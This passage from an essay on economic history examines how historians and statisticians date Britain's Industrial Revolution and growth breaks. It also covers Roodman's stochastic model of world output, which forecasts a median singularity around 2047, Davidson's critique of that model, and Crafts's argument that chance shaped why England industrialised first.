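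If the law holds, the date it gives has some meaning. If the Industrial Revolution was instead a one-off transition, steady growth should follow it, and the old figures contain no information about when the next transition will come. AI Impacts adds that a break from the trend would suggest that particular new technologies can change growth worldwide, which would make those technologies more useful to study than the growth curve.

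Treating past accelerations as phase transitions doesn't make another one unlikely. Garfinkel thinks that someone who knew only that growth had jumped twice before should put the chance of at least one more jump above 50%, though lower than if growth had followed a hyperbola. Christiano's forecast from history alone was "maybe, maybe not". He thought that was enough to reject the assumption that the future will resemble the recent past, but he looked at developments in technology for anything more precise.

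## When the Industrial Revolution began, judged in hindsight

Britain's Industrial Revolution is the best-documented takeoff. Historians have estimated British output for every year since 1270, and they know what followed the Industrial Revolution. Even so, statistical studies date the change in growth anywhere from 1582 to 1853, and one researcher denies that a takeoff occurred.

### Rostow's take-off

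The American economic historian Walt Rostow made "take-off" a standard term in the 1950s. In *The Stages of Economic Growth* (1960), he dated Britain's take-off to 1783–1802. He argued that during a take-off, growth becomes an economy's normal condition within a few decades at most. He set three conditions: investment had to rise from 5% of national income or less to more than 10%, at least one large manufacturing industry had to grow very fast (in Britain, cotton), and institutions had to emerge that let growth spread to the rest of the economy.

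The economist Simon Kuznets checked the first condition against figures at a conference in 1960. For the countries and dates on Rostow's list, the available figures did not show investment doubling its share of income so quickly. Kuznets also complained that much of Rostow's description fitted the stages before and after the take-off equally well, so no one could tell from the data where it began or ended. Nicholas Crafts later estimated that Britain's investment share did roughly double, but over about seventy years, from 1760 to 1830.

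*War, pandemics, and modern economic growth in Europe* (Prados de la Escosura and Rodríguez-Caballero, 2022) summarises Kuznets's definition of modern economic growth as a sustained rise in output per person or per hour while the population also grows. Such growth does not require a sudden burst and could have begun slowly, long before 1783.

### A smaller weight for cotton

When Rostow wrote, the available figures seemed to show a burst of growth. Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole, whose figures became standard in the 1960s, estimated that industrial growth jumped from under 1% a year to 3.4% in the 1780s. In the 1980s, Crafts and Knick Harley roughly halved these estimates, mainly by giving cotton less weight.

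An index of industrial output is a weighted average, and each industry's weight should match its share of the total. Cotton was still a small industry in 1770 but grew extraordinarily fast. Suppose cotton grows by 8.5% a year and everything else by 1.6%, the rates Pereira (2010), in *Localized or Generalized Growth?*, found for cotton goods and woollen cloth late in the century. If cotton's weight is 25%, industry as a whole grows by 3.3% a year. If it is 5%, industry grows by 1.9%. Historians who agree on how much cotton was produced can therefore still disagree about whether there was a burst of industrial growth, because they give cotton different weights.

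The table compares older and newer estimates. The rates for Hoffmann's older index, from 1955, and for Crafts and Harley's industrial index come from Pereira.

| Estimate | Quantity | Earlier growth per year | Later growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deane and Cole | Industry | under 1% | 3.4% in the 1780s |
| Hoffmann | Industry | 1.0% before 1780 | 3.4% in 1780–1800 |
| Crafts and Harley | Industry | 0.7% before 1773 | 1.7% in 1773–1800 |
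| Crafts and Harley | Whole economy | 0.6% before 1780 | 1.4% in 1780–1800, 1.9% in 1800–1830 |

Slower growth after 1780 also means that Britain was richer before 1780 than people had thought, because the estimates work back from better-known nineteenth-century figures. If industrial output was 100 in 1800 and had grown by 3.4% a year for twenty years, it was 51 in 1780. At 1.7% a year, it was 71. The revision therefore moved some of the growth into earlier centuries, and historians still had to work out when it happened.

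Critics such as Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson replied that nobody can assign reliable weights to so many industries and that the estimates miss much of the work done outside factories. The economist Peter Temin pointed out that Britain was also exporting more paper, soap and woollens, which suggests that progress extended well beyond cotton and iron.

In 2015, Stephen Broadberry and colleagues published yearly estimates of output for England from 1270 to 1700 and for Great Britain from then until 1870, built up from farming, industry and services. Crafts and Mills (2016) report in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth* that these estimates show an acceleration much like Crafts and Harley's and far milder than Deane and Cole's. Output per person had already grown by an average of about 0.2% a year over the five centuries before the Industrial Revolution. A large part of that gain came when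 the Black Death left fewer people to share the land.

### How a break test picks a year

With a yearly series, a statistician can estimate the date of the break from the data instead of arguing from narrative. The usual method takes each candidate year, fits one straight line to the logarithm of output before it and another after it, and picks the year that gives the smallest sum of squared errors. This treats growth as constant within each period, as in the earlier example.

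Some year always fits best, even if growth never changed. The statistician then tests whether two lines fit so much better than one that chance is an unlikely explanation. Because the year was chosen as the most favourable of many, the test has to be stricter than for a year named in advance. In one of Pereira's tests the score had to exceed 25.1, while about 6 would be enough for a known date and well-behaved data.

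To find several breaks, Prados de la Escosura and Rodríguez-Caballero use a procedure by the econometricians Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron. It tests for one break, then for a second given the first, and so on. The user must choose the minimum time between breaks, which the two researchers set separately for each country.

A break date can also have a confidence interval. If growth did change abruptly, the method used to calculate a 95% interval would capture the true date in 95 out of 100 repetitions of history. The interval is narrow when the change is large compared with the usual ups and downs in growth. British output was very noisy. Crafts and Mills calculated that the variance of actual yearly growth was between 35 and 250 times that of trend growth.

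If growth changed gradually, there is no true break date for the interval to contain. Suppose the growth rate rises by the same small amount every year from 1700 onwards. Two straight lines then fit best when they meet in the middle of the record. The estimated break is 1750 with data up to 1800, 1775 with data up to 1850, and 1800 with data up to 1900. The test will correctly reject constant growth each time, but the estimated date depends only on where the record starts and ends.

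A researcher can guard against this by fitting curves instead of straight lines. Pereira preferred a curved trend for 15 of his 27 series and still found breaks in most of them, although the curve he used allows only one kind of gradual change.

### The breaks in British output

Pereira searched the years from 1750 to 1800 and found a break in every series except coal, copper and two counts of patents. The breaks came in 1773 for woollen cloth, 1777 for paper, 1781 for linen and cotton yarn, and 1790 for iron. Growth usually rose afterwards, which he took as evidence that the Industrial Revolution reached well beyond cotton and iron. That conclusion seems sound for the group, but some individual dates are poorly supported. The breaks in sugar and malt fall in 1797 and 1798, so the "new trend" in each rests on two or three years of data. This search also could not have found a break in 1600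 or 1822, because it covered only 1750–1800 and he searched 1800–1850 separately.

In earlier work, Crafts and Mills found breaks in 1776 and 1831 in an index of industrial output. For their 2016 study, they used Broadberry's longer series, extended to 1913. The table shows the trend growth rates they estimated for the period after the Black Death.

| Series | Trend growth per year |
|---|---|
| Output per person | 0.03% to 1663, 0.84% to 1707, 0.27% to 1822, then 1.03% |
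| Industrial output per person | 0.15% to 1663, 0.63% to 1822, then 1.62% |
| Total output | −0.15% to 1476, 0.60% to 1781, then 2.04% |
| Total industrial output | −0.34% to 1446, 0.67% to 1781, then 2.66% |

Crafts and Mills thought the automatic methods unsuitable for a series in which one year's deviation from trend carries over into the next, so they chose these break years by eye, starting from Broadberry's account of the period. Their confidence intervals therefore apply only to the growth rates. For example, they put growth in output per person after 1822 at between 0.97% and 1.09% a year, but that range assumes the break came in 1822 and can't be used to judge whether it came in 1815 or 1830 instead.

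Those intervals are narrow partly because the fitted trend consists of straight lines. When Crafts and Mills fitted a smooth trend that could bend anywhere, the margin of error grew to about 0.8 percentage points, and no difference in trend growth between periods was statistically significant. They considered this result too pessimistic because it would imply that even in the nineteenth century a forecaster could not rule out a return to stagnation.

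They fitted total output better by replacing the last straight line with a curve. Their constants imply that growth in total output jumped from 0.6% to about 1.4% a year after 1781, then climbed gradually to a peak of 2.27% in 1857. Growth in industrial output jumped from 0.7% to about 1.9% and reached 2.99% in 1842. About half of the acceleration was therefore spread over the following sixty or seventy years and can't be assigned a single date.

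Other researchers estimated the break dates statistically and got different years from similar data. David Greasley and colleagues allowed exactly two breaks between 1270 and 2011 and found them in 1582 and 1853. Crafts and Mills dismiss that analysis as superficial. Prados de la Escosura and Rodríguez-Caballero criticise Crafts and Mills for fixing the dates beforehand, since anyone who picks a date "from history" has usually looked at the series first. In their own search, they found that Britain's output per person was on a rising trend from the early 1600s. Across six European countries, they found clusters of breaks around 1620–1650 and 1800–1830, among others. When they treat Britain and the Netherlands as one economy, they see growth emerging gradually after the Black Death, which would put the origins of modern growth in the fourteenth century.

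### English productivity since 1250

After a plague, output and earnings per person can rise even if nobody has invented anything, because each survivor has more land. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, tried to remove this effect and date the start of productivity growth in England, meaning growth in what people could produce from given amounts of land, labour and capital.

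They used averages for each decade from the 1250s to the 1860s. Wages are those of unskilled building workers, adjusted for prices. Population comes from reconstructions of births and deaths after 1540 and from village and manor records before that. They did not use the economist Gregory Clark's existing population series for the earlier period, because he had built it using an assumption about productivity, which they wanted to measure.

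In its simplest form, their model is

w = φ − α·l + a

where w is the logarithm of the real wage, l the logarithm of the number of workers, a the logarithm of productivity, and φ a constant. The constant α measures how far wages fall when more people work the same land. If we know α, we can subtract the effect of population from wages and call the rest productivity.

The Black Death makes it possible to estimate α because it killed a large part of the population for reasons unrelated to the economy. Comparing wages and population in the 1340s with those in the 1360s gives an α of 0.70, which means that halving the population raises wages by about 62% if productivity doesn't change. The comparison omits the 1350s because landlords were holding wages down by law.

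When wages are plotted against population, the points for three centuries lie along a single line. Population halved between 1300 and 1450 while wages rose, then population recovered and wages fell. By 1630 both were almost exactly back at their 1300 levels. After that, wages and population began to rise together, which is possible only if productivity was growing.

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson began by treating every decade from the 1550s to the 1800s as equally likely to be when growth began, then used the data to update the probabilities. The most likely decade is the 1600s, and the next two are almost as likely. In the 2021 working paper behind the article, they put the probability that growth began before 1640, and so before the English Civil War, at 60%, and the probability that it began before 1680, and so before the Glorious Revolution of 1688, at 73%.

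Those probabilities are less decisive than the headline date of 1600 suggests. Thirteen of the 26 decades they considered fall before 1680, so the probability was 50% before they looked at any data. Six centuries of wages and population raised it to 73%. They argue that historians should look for the causes of growth before the Glorious Revolution, and the evidence favours this, but it leaves about one chance in four that productivity growth began in 1680 or later. (Whether the event was partly an accident is a separate question.)

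The estimate of zero growth before 1600 is also uncertain, with a 95% range of −1% to 1% per decade in their main model. Kremer's population figures for 1200 to 1500 imply productivity growth of about 0.4% per decade, which falls within that range. The English data are therefore consistent with both complete stagnation and the slow acceleration that Kremer described.

### Land, coal and the second acceleration

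The estimated size of the later acceleration depends heavily on how the model treats land. Coal gradually ended energy's dependence on land. It supplied 11% of the energy used in England and Wales in 1560, half in 1700 and 92% in 1850. A growing population then needed less land, so each extra worker lowered wages by less.

Bouscasse and his colleagues let land become gradually less important in production after 1760. They measured this change using rents, which would have soared if land had remained as important while labour and capital multiplied. Rents rose only modestly. They estimate that doubling both labour and capital on a fixed amount of land would have raised output by about 38% before 1760 and by 64% in 1860.

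| Model | Growth per decade after 1600 | Growth per decade after 1810 |
|---|---|---|
| Wages and population only | 4% (2 to 9) | 19% (17 to 22) |
| With capital added | 3% (1 to 5) | 16% (11 to 20) |
| With land's role falling after 1760 | 2% (1 to 4) | 5% (3 to 8) |

The figures in brackets are 95% ranges. The last row is their preferred version. It makes the Industrial Revolution look almost mild because it credits much of the growth in output to escaping the limits of land instead of to productivity. It doesn't lower the growth of output itself. An economist who counts the steam engine as higher productivity could reasonably prefer the 16%.

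The second date is much less certain than the first because the model fixes that break at 1810, so the ranges in the table leave out any doubt about the year. An earlier draft, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2023), put the second break in 1760 and found growth of 3% per decade before it and 6% after. The original draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021), gave 4% per decade for 1600 to 1810. The first date stayed at 1600 through all these changes, which counts in its favour.

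The 2023 draft also includes a test that allows only one break, which can fall in either period. The probability forms two peaks, with 54% on the years from 1570 to 1670 and 39% on the years from 1760 to 1860. An economist who insisted on a single start for English growth would have to choose between two dates about two hundred years apart, with the data only slightly favouring the earlier one.

All of this assumes that wages reflected what workers produced. If landlords and employers gradually lost the power to underpay workers, that change would have raised wages, and the model would have counted the increase as productivity growth. The three economists think such a change was probably too slow to matter much.

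### Nielsen's straight line

Ron Nielsen, a researcher at Griffith University in Australia, thinks there is no break to find. His *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth* uses the same trick as Yakovenko's work on population: if growth is hyperbolic with B = 1, then one divided by output falls along a straight line. For Maddison's estimates of world output from 1000 to 1955, in billions of 1990 dollars, he gets

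1/output = 0.01684 − 0.000008539·t

where t is the calendar year. The line reaches zero in 1972. World output left it around 1955 and has since grown more slowly. Nielsen sees no bend at the Industrial Revolution, and so no takeoff. In Nielsen (2016), *Unified Growth Theory Contradicted by the Absence of Takeoffs*, he uses the same plots to reject Galor's takeoff dates of 1750 and 1900.

The formula implies a growth rate of 1/(1972 − t), so it can be tested against growth as well as output. The table compares the implied rate with Roodman's series, which relies on Maddison for most of these years.

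| Period | Growth per year on Nielsen's curve | Growth per year in Roodman's series |
|---|---|---|
| 1400–1500 | 0.19% | 0.37% |
| 1600–1700 | 0.31% | 0.13% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.49% | 0.52% |
| 1820–1870 | 0.80% | 0.84% |
| 1870–1913 | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| 1950–1960 | 6.2% | 4.6% |

Nielsen's curve fits the data very well from 1700 to 1870, when most people would look for a takeoff, but poorly before and after. In Roodman's series, growth quadruples between the seventeenth century and the period from 1700 to 1820, while on the curve it rises by a little over half. This looks like a takeoff when measured from the seventeenth century, but much less like one when measured from the fifteenth.

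These misses are hard to see on the plot because the reciprocals of large outputs all fall in a thin strip at the bottom. Maddison puts world output in 1913 at about $2.7 trillion. Nielsen's formula gives $2.0 trillion, more than a quarter too low, yet on the graph the 1913 gap is less than 2% of the line's height at the year 1000. Nielsen points out that reciprocals magnify small deviations when the economy is small. For the same reason, they shrink deviations when the economy is large, as it was during the Industrial Revolution.

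A change in one country is also hard to detect in world totals. Britain produced about a twentieth of world output in 1820. If its growth rose from 0.6% to 2.0% a year, as in Crafts and Mills's trends, that added about 0.07 percentage points to world growth. Nielsen leaves Britain to later work but tests Western Europe separately and finds a straight line there too, from 1500 to 1900. However, Maddison gives no figure between 1700 and 1820 for most regions, and a single average for those 120 years cannot show whether growth changed in 1750.

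In his regional fits, the lines reach zero in 1897 for the former Soviet Union, 1929 for Western Europe and 2040 for Asia. Hyperbolas with different singularity dates do not add up to another hyperbola, so the straight line for the whole world cannot reflect a single law that holds in every region. At least some of its straightness must come from regional differences cancelling out.

Nielsen needs two lines to fit the data for Africa, and the growth rate rises from about 0.15% to 0.66% a year where the second replaces the first, around 1820. He does not call this a takeoff, since Galor's theory requires a jump from stagnation and Africa was already growing. But a lasting, fourfold rise in the growth rate is a takeoff in the ordinary sense. Yakovenko plotted population in the same way and found a bend around 1700.

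The Industrial Revolution could have made a difference even if world output followed a smooth curve. For output to stay on Nielsen's line, its growth rate had to rise from 0.45% a year in 1750 to 4.5% in 1950. If growth had stayed at the 1750 rate, output in 1950 would have been about a quarter of what the line requires. Something had to keep raising the growth rate, and factories and steam engines are the obvious candidates. Nielsen's best argument is against Galor's picture of long stagnation followed by a sudden escape, which gets little support from the data on world output.

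### Definitions and facts

The table puts the main dates in order.

| Date | What changed | Who gives it, and on what basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1582 and 1853 | British output per person | Greasley and colleagues, by a search for exactly two breaks |
| About 1600 | English productivity | Bouscasse and colleagues, as the likeliest decade |
| Early 1600s | British output per person | Prados de la Escosura and Rodríguez-Caballero, by a search for several breaks |
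| 1663 and 1822 | British output per person | Crafts and Mills, by eye |
| 1773 or 1780 | British industrial output | Pereira, by a search, using Crafts and Harley's index or Hoffmann's |
| 1781 | British total and industrial output | Crafts and Mills, by eye |
| 1783–1802 | Investment, leading industries and institutions | Rostow, by historical judgement |
| 1810 | English productivity, second rise | Bouscasse and colleagues, by assumption |
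| None | World and regional output | Nielsen, from reciprocal plots |

Some of these dates differ because they are for different measures of growth. In the same study, using the same source, Crafts and Mills give 1781 for total output and 1822 for output per person. Total output could take off four decades earlier because population was growing fast. Between 1730 and 1800, English productivity rose while real wages slipped, because the growing population put downward pressure on pay. A historian of living standards should therefore expect to get a different date from a historian of technology.

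They also need to agree on how much growth counts. Productivity growth of 2% per decade is a clear change from zero, but at that rate productivity takes about 350 years to double, and Rostow wouldn't have called that a take-off. Stating the quantity and the threshold would settle this part of the argument without new evidence.

Other disputes are about what happened. Clark's estimates imply that productivity in England was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, while Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that it nearly doubled between 1500 and 1850. The estimates differ partly because medieval land rents are hard to measure. In one version of Clark's series, rents fall by 32% between 1250 and 1500, and in the next they rise by 45%. Clark also later corrected an error in his 2010 series that had created a false drop of 22% in the 1540s. Historians dispute how many days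 a year people worked too, and allowing for longer working years raises the estimates of productivity growth to 3% and 6% per decade.

Economic historians have also revised growth estimates for the years after 1800. Crafts (2019), in *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution*, updated estimates published in the early 1980s and found that productivity growth peaked twice, in the third quarters of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, whereas the older estimates had shown a U-shape.

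Better records could narrow some of these disputes, and agreed definitions would remove others. But two hundred years or more after the event, the start date of English productivity growth is still very uncertain, even with one definition, one model and one set of data. Growth most likely began around 1600, but the late seventeenth and eighteenth centuries remain possible.

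## A random model of world output and its forecast of 2047

For English productivity, Bouscasse and his colleagues could put a probability on each decade. Forecasts of the next takeoff have usually lacked that. They give a date, sometimes with a margin of error for the fit, but they don't allow for luck in history itself. Roodman, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, built a model that does. He fitted it to world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019 and got a full probability distribution for the singularity date, with a median of 2047. It is the most developed attempt of this kind. (The paper dates from 2020, though he posted it as a preprint only in 2026.)

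### Putting chance into the equation

Roodman began with a simulated economy that had four inputs (people, machines, skills and technology) and no randomness. All four contribute to output, and part of the output is reinvested in each. He ran the simulation twice, changing only the starting amounts, so that the second run began with 0.3% less of everything except people. In the first run, the economy hardly changes for thousands of years and then explodes around 1800, a date he had aimed for. In the second, it declines for ever.

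No general formula gives the date in a system like this. Roodman therefore replaced it with a simpler model that has only one quantity, output, and used chance to stand in for some of what he had left out. With Y for output, the equation is

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B))·dW

The first term, s·Y^(1+B), represents reinvestment and by itself gives the familiar hyperbola. Roodman's plain-language essay uses round numbers to show why reinvestment can make growth accelerate. Suppose an economy has one unit of each of the four inputs and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, reinvestment doubles every input. Twice the workers, machines and skills alone would double output, and twice the technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. With four times as much to reinvest, the next generation adds four units to each input instead of one. Each input triples, from 2 to 6, and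 output rises ninefold to 36.

The second term, δ·Y, is depreciation. When δ is negative, the economy loses a fixed percentage each year as machines wear out and people forget skills. The fitted loss is about 0.003% a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. That is far too low for machines, but Roodman thinks a very low rate can make sense if people mainly accumulate ideas over millennia.

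The last term adds the shocks. In each short interval, dW is a random draw that averages zero, and σ sets how large the shocks are. A bad draw, such as a plague or a lost invention, lowers output and therefore reinvestment. Growth is then slower afterwards, which can delay later gains in output.

Roodman chose the square root in the last term for mathematical convenience, and he warns that it may misstate how random history has been. The fitted constants suggest that it does. They imply a typical yearly shock of about 0.5% of output in 10,000 BCE and 10% in 2019, but in his series, world output since 1950 has never fallen by more than 0.7% or grown by more than 7.3% in a year.

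If we track Y^(−B) instead of Y, the equation becomes one that the mathematician William Feller studied in 1951 and that financial economists still use. Y^(−B) is large when the economy is small and reaches zero when output becomes infinite. It falls in a straight line on a plain hyperbola, but in the random version it fluctuates on the way down, and the fluctuations shrink as it approaches zero. Feller's solution gives the probability of any later level of output, given an earlier one, without simulation.

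### Fitting the model to twelve thousand years

Roodman's output series has 36 points and ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion in 1990 prices. He filled the gaps in Maddison's income figures before 1500 by assuming that income rose and fell with population. This assumption makes average income drop from $551 to $541 between 1300 and 1400, although historians think that Europeans who survived the Black Death became richer.

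Roodman fitted the model by maximum likelihood. For any choice of constants, the equation gives the probability of each output figure given the one before it, such as the probability of a figure close to $741 billion in 1820 if output was $397 billion in 1700. Multiplying these probabilities over all 35 steps gives the likelihood, and he chose the constants that maximize it. He gave the oldest figures about a third of the weight of modern ones because they are so uncertain.

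The result is the estimate of B used in earlier sections, 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05. To check the method, he generated artificial histories with a known B and tried to recover it. The estimates were right on average, with a typical error of 0.05, compared with 0.14 for the kind of regression Kremer used. This is a best case for his method, because the artificial histories obeyed his equation exactly.

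The fit is strong evidence of acceleration. Roodman also fitted a version of the model in which growth has no tendency to speed up, and a standard test overwhelmingly rejected that version.

### Histories that might have happened

With the constants fixed, the model can simulate history from 10,000 BCE repeatedly, with different random shocks each time. Roodman shows twenty such histories. In one, output explodes by 3000 BCE, and he imagines that someone invented the wheel a thousand years early and other breakthroughs followed. In others, output has not exploded by 5000 CE. The median explosion date is 1527. Applying his formulas to the fitted constants gives a 95% range of about 2400 BCE to 9000 CE.

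So even if B were known exactly and the equation were true, nobody in 10,000 BCE could have dated the takeoff to within several thousand years. This uncertainty comes from randomness in the growth process itself, so better data would not remove it.

Actual output stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories. A little over half of them explode by 2019, so real history has been slightly slower than typical. The close match is less impressive than it sounds, because Roodman estimated the constants from the same record and the simulated histories vary enormously. He considers the model the best statistical description of world economic history he has seen, but suggests that this is worth little.

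### What the range around 2047 covers

When the simulations start from output in 2019 instead, the median date is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The range has shrunk from millennia to decades mainly because so little time is left before output becomes infinite in the model. Y^(−B), which reaches zero when output becomes infinite, fell from 0.77 in 10,000 BCE to 0.002 in 2019, a drop of 99.7%.

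In the model, chance moves the takeoff date by an amount roughly proportional to the time remaining. A disaster that destroyed a tenth of output would have delayed the median date by nearly 800 years if it struck in 10,000 BCE, but by less than two years if it struck in 2019. From either starting point, the wait in 95% of histories is between about two thirds and a little over one and a half times the median, so relative to the time remaining, the date is hardly more predictable now than it was in 10,000 BCE.

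The 16 years reflect imprecision in the estimated constants, and are roughly twice the standard error of 8.1 years that Roodman reports for the median. Randomness in the process adds separate uncertainty. Even with the constants held at their best values, 95% of histories that start in 2019 explode between 2038 and 2062. Combining the two sources of uncertainty as if they were independent gives a range of roughly 2029 to 2069.

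The percentile charts in Roodman's essay do combine them, by giving each simulated history slightly different constants. Davidson reports a similarly wide range for the first year of 30% growth, which comes a few years before the singularity. In Roodman's model, the median for that year is 2043, and the 80% range is 2034 to 2065.

As Roodman points out, none of these ranges accounts for the possibility that the equation is wrong. The model gives a chance of about 1 in 10^69 that output will never become infinite. Roodman does not believe that figure. Its extreme confidence comes from assuming that one equation with fixed constants governs both the past and the future.

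### Other data, other dates

Roodman fitted the model to four versions of the output series. Two go back to one million BCE, and two use yearly figures after 1950 instead of roughly one per decade.

| Data begin | Figures after 1950 | B | Median date from 2019 | Standard error of date | Chance of never exploding, from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million BCE | Yearly | 0.52 | 2060 | 9 years | 98% |
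| 1 million BCE | Every tenth year | 0.63 | 2041 | 7 years | 61% |
| 10,000 BCE | Yearly | 0.43 | 2073 | 14 years | 15% |
| 10,000 BCE | Every tenth year | 0.55 | 2047 | 8 years | Almost zero |

B is well above zero in all four fits, and the test rejects steady exponential growth in each. The median dates span 32 years. Roodman mildly prefers the last row, partly because it leaves out the time before language, when inventions may have spread no faster than the descendants of their inventors.

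Taken literally, the first row means that civilisation was a fluke. Of 99 simulated histories that begin a million years ago, only one explodes, and the rest never escape decay. Roodman suggests that perhaps we should not be surprised to find ourselves in the rare history that produced people able to study it. He also suggests that the model may leave out too much, and he has no doubt that it leaves out a good deal. The second explanation seems enough by itself, particularly as the estimates in the last column are very imprecise.

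Large changes to the ancient figures moved the median forecast by only a few years. In another check, Roodman cut the oldest output figures to 37% of their value, with smaller cuts for later ones, and the median moved to 2050. When he instead raised the oldest figures 2.7-fold, it moved to 2043. These changes smoothly steepen or flatten the whole series, so they don't test the effect of a large error in a single figure, such as the one for the year 1.

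Fitting the model to world population instead of output changes the forecast much more. Over twelve thousand years of data, the exponent B is 0.56, almost the same as for output, but the median date of the singularity is 2175, 128 years later than for output, with a standard error of 48 years. The later date comes largely from the fall in birth rates.

The median year is 2028 for output per person and 2065 for income per person in France, which Roodman used to represent the richest economies. These two forecasts deserve little weight. The equation assumes that a quantity feeds its own growth, which makes less sense for a ratio. When the simulations for either series start in 10,000 BCE, the median history explodes by 6600 BCE.

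### Forecasting known history

In a harder test, Roodman fitted the model only to data up to 1700 and simulated the next 120 years many times. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations, so only about one in twenty grew as much. In his exchange with Garfinkel, he put the figure at about one in ten. He then repeated the test for 14 dates from 1600 to 2019, each time using only earlier data.

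Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile of the model's forecasts, even after the model was refitted to include the faster growth up to 1820 and 1870, respectively. But the four most recent observations, from 1990 to 2019, were all low in the predicted distribution.

If the model were right, the 14 results would be scattered evenly between 0 and 100%, and one result would not help predict the next. A single result above the 90th percentile would not be evidence against the model, since one in ten should be that high. Any particular three in a row would all be that high only once in a thousand times. Such a run could start at any of 12 places in the list, so the chance of seeing at least one is about 1%.

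When the model misses in the same direction several times in a row, its equation is leaving out something that had a lasting effect on growth. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than earlier history would suggest. A formal test of his preferred fit also finds that neighbouring results are correlated, contrary to the model's assumption that they are independent.

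The range around 2047 can easily be too narrow because the model treats errors in different years as independent. Ten independent yearly errors of 1% mostly cancel and typically add up to about 3%, but ten in the same direction add up to 10%. The model has large shocks that quickly average out, whereas the record since 1950 has small yearly shocks and a shortfall that has lasted for decades.

### Davidson's criticism

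Davidson objects that models of this kind imply that the world economy should already be growing by about 7% a year, which is plainly false. The model calculates expected growth from the size of the economy, without using recent growth rates. If growth was slow last decade, the model counts that as chance and predicts that growth will return fully to the rate expected for an economy of that size.

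When output grows more slowly than the model predicts, the forecast date moves later. For example, if output grows by 3% a year until 2029 and the model's constants don't change, the economy will be a third larger by then, but the median date will have moved from 2047 to about 2053.

Davidson's alternative, which he calls the growth multiplier, keeps the historical pattern of rising growth but starts from the average of the past twenty years, about 3.5%. It predicts explosive growth about 40 years later than Roodman's model does, a gap more than twice the 16-year width of the stated range. Going by growth data alone, Davidson gives his version more weight, but someone who thinks the slowdown since 1960 is temporary could reasonably stay with Roodman's. We can't yet tell from the growth record which model is right.

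Davidson's other criticism is that the feedback from output to population broke down around 1880, when richer people began to have fewer children. Roodman's equation has no population variable, so it can't account for the change. Its forecast uses a value of B estimated mostly from centuries when the feedback still worked. Davidson would trust such models only if AI systems could replace human workers. If he is right, the 2047 date depends on a technology whose arrival the model doesn't predict.

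Roodman replies, in effect, that steady growth is the stranger thing to explain. Standard growth models produce it by assuming that technology and the workforce grow at constant rates. If all the inputs depend on output instead, growth typically speeds up without limit or dies away. The economist Charles Jones has proposed population growth as the underlying source of steady growth. But US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while output per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820. Roodman therefore finds it hard to rule out that the past two centuries are a pause in a longer acceleration.

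Davidson answers that growth depends on the number of researchers, which has risen exponentially even as population growth slowed. Each further advance takes more research than the last, so the extra effort has produced only steady growth. On this account, growth has been steady because two trends happened to offset each other, and it should slow when the number of researchers grows more slowly. Davidson thinks there is about a 75% chance that models of this type explain the recent period. Neither of them expects growth to stay at its present rate indefinitely, but they disagree about whether it would speed up or slow down without advanced AI.

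### Infinity as a sign of instability

Roodman does not take the infinity literally. He agrees with Johansen and Sornette that a singularity marks the point where a model has been extended too far and some factor it omits has become important.

He suggests several candidates. Inventions take time to spread, but in the equation they spread instantly. The delay rules out infinite output but would still allow output to become enormous. People also change how much they save, invest and consume when circumstances change, but in the model their behaviour is fixed. Production also uses up energy and natural resources.

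To explore the last of these, Roodman returned to his simulated economy with four inputs and added natural resources as a fifth. These resources renew slowly, and economic activity depletes them. At first they speed up growth, and the economy heads for an explosion about a thousand years earlier than it did without them. As the explosion approaches, the economy uses resources faster than they renew, the stock collapses, and output falls to zero. The simulation is crude, since nobody in it conserves resources or looks for substitutes. But it shows that an economy can accelerate for thousands of years, much like the real one, and then crash before output becomes infinite.

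Roodman therefore takes the infinities as evidence that growth is unstable, and suspects that any reassuringly stable model leaves out something important. He thinks another economic explosion is likely if the long-run pattern continues, and that AI is the most plausible cause. But a collapse or a more complicated path would also fit his interpretation.

On that reading, 2047 is a rough guide to how long the fitted law could last, and the law may break down much earlier. Von Foerster's population curve had its singularity in 2026, but the population growth rate began to fall in the 1960s.

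## Models in which takeoff is certain but its date is left to chance

In Roodman's simulated histories, which all use the same equation, almost every economy takes off, but the dates differ by thousands of years. Economic historians had reached a similar idea decades earlier by considering an old question about England and France.

### England, France and the error term

By the 1970s, historians had offered many explanations for England's lead in the Industrial Revolution, including the backward farming of the Continent and the British personality. In *Industrial Revolution in England and France*, a working paper he later published as an article in 1977, Crafts (1975) argued that the question "why was England first?" can't be answered.

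He narrowed it to the two cotton-spinning inventions that many historians treated as decisive, James Hargreaves's spinning jenny and Richard Arkwright's water frame. A social scientist would normally explain the date of such an event with a regression:

date = a + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + … + e

The Xs are possible causes, such as wages, markets and scientific knowledge, and e is an error term for everything else. Estimating the equation takes many observations, but there was only one first industrial revolution, so nobody can tell how much of its date came from the Xs and how much from e. Some features of England that historians list as advantages may have held it back.

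Most historians thought e reflected ignorance, which more research would reduce. Crafts thought that part of it could be real chance, because inventors search without knowing what they will find or when. British ironmasters, for example, began looking in the 1730s for a way to make wrought iron with coal, and took half a century to find one.

On this view, causes change the odds but don't determine the result. Suppose that from 1700 onwards English inventors have a 3% chance each year of making the decisive inventions and French inventors have a 2% chance. The probability that someone succeeds by 1800 is over 99%, but the 90% range for the date runs from about 1701 to 1760, and France comes first in 40% of histories. An observer of only one history could not tell which country had the better odds. Crafts compares the problem to Walsall's 2–0 win over Arsenal in an FA Cup tie of the early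 1930s, which does not prove that Walsall was the better team.

He therefore separates "why the eighteenth century?" from "why England?". The first may have a good answer even if the second doesn't.

Early luck can also compound, because one invention raises the chance of the next. England's clear technical lead in 1790 therefore doesn't show that it had the better odds in 1740. Compounding luck would also help explain Garfinkel's puzzle about why one small island produced so many of the key inventions.

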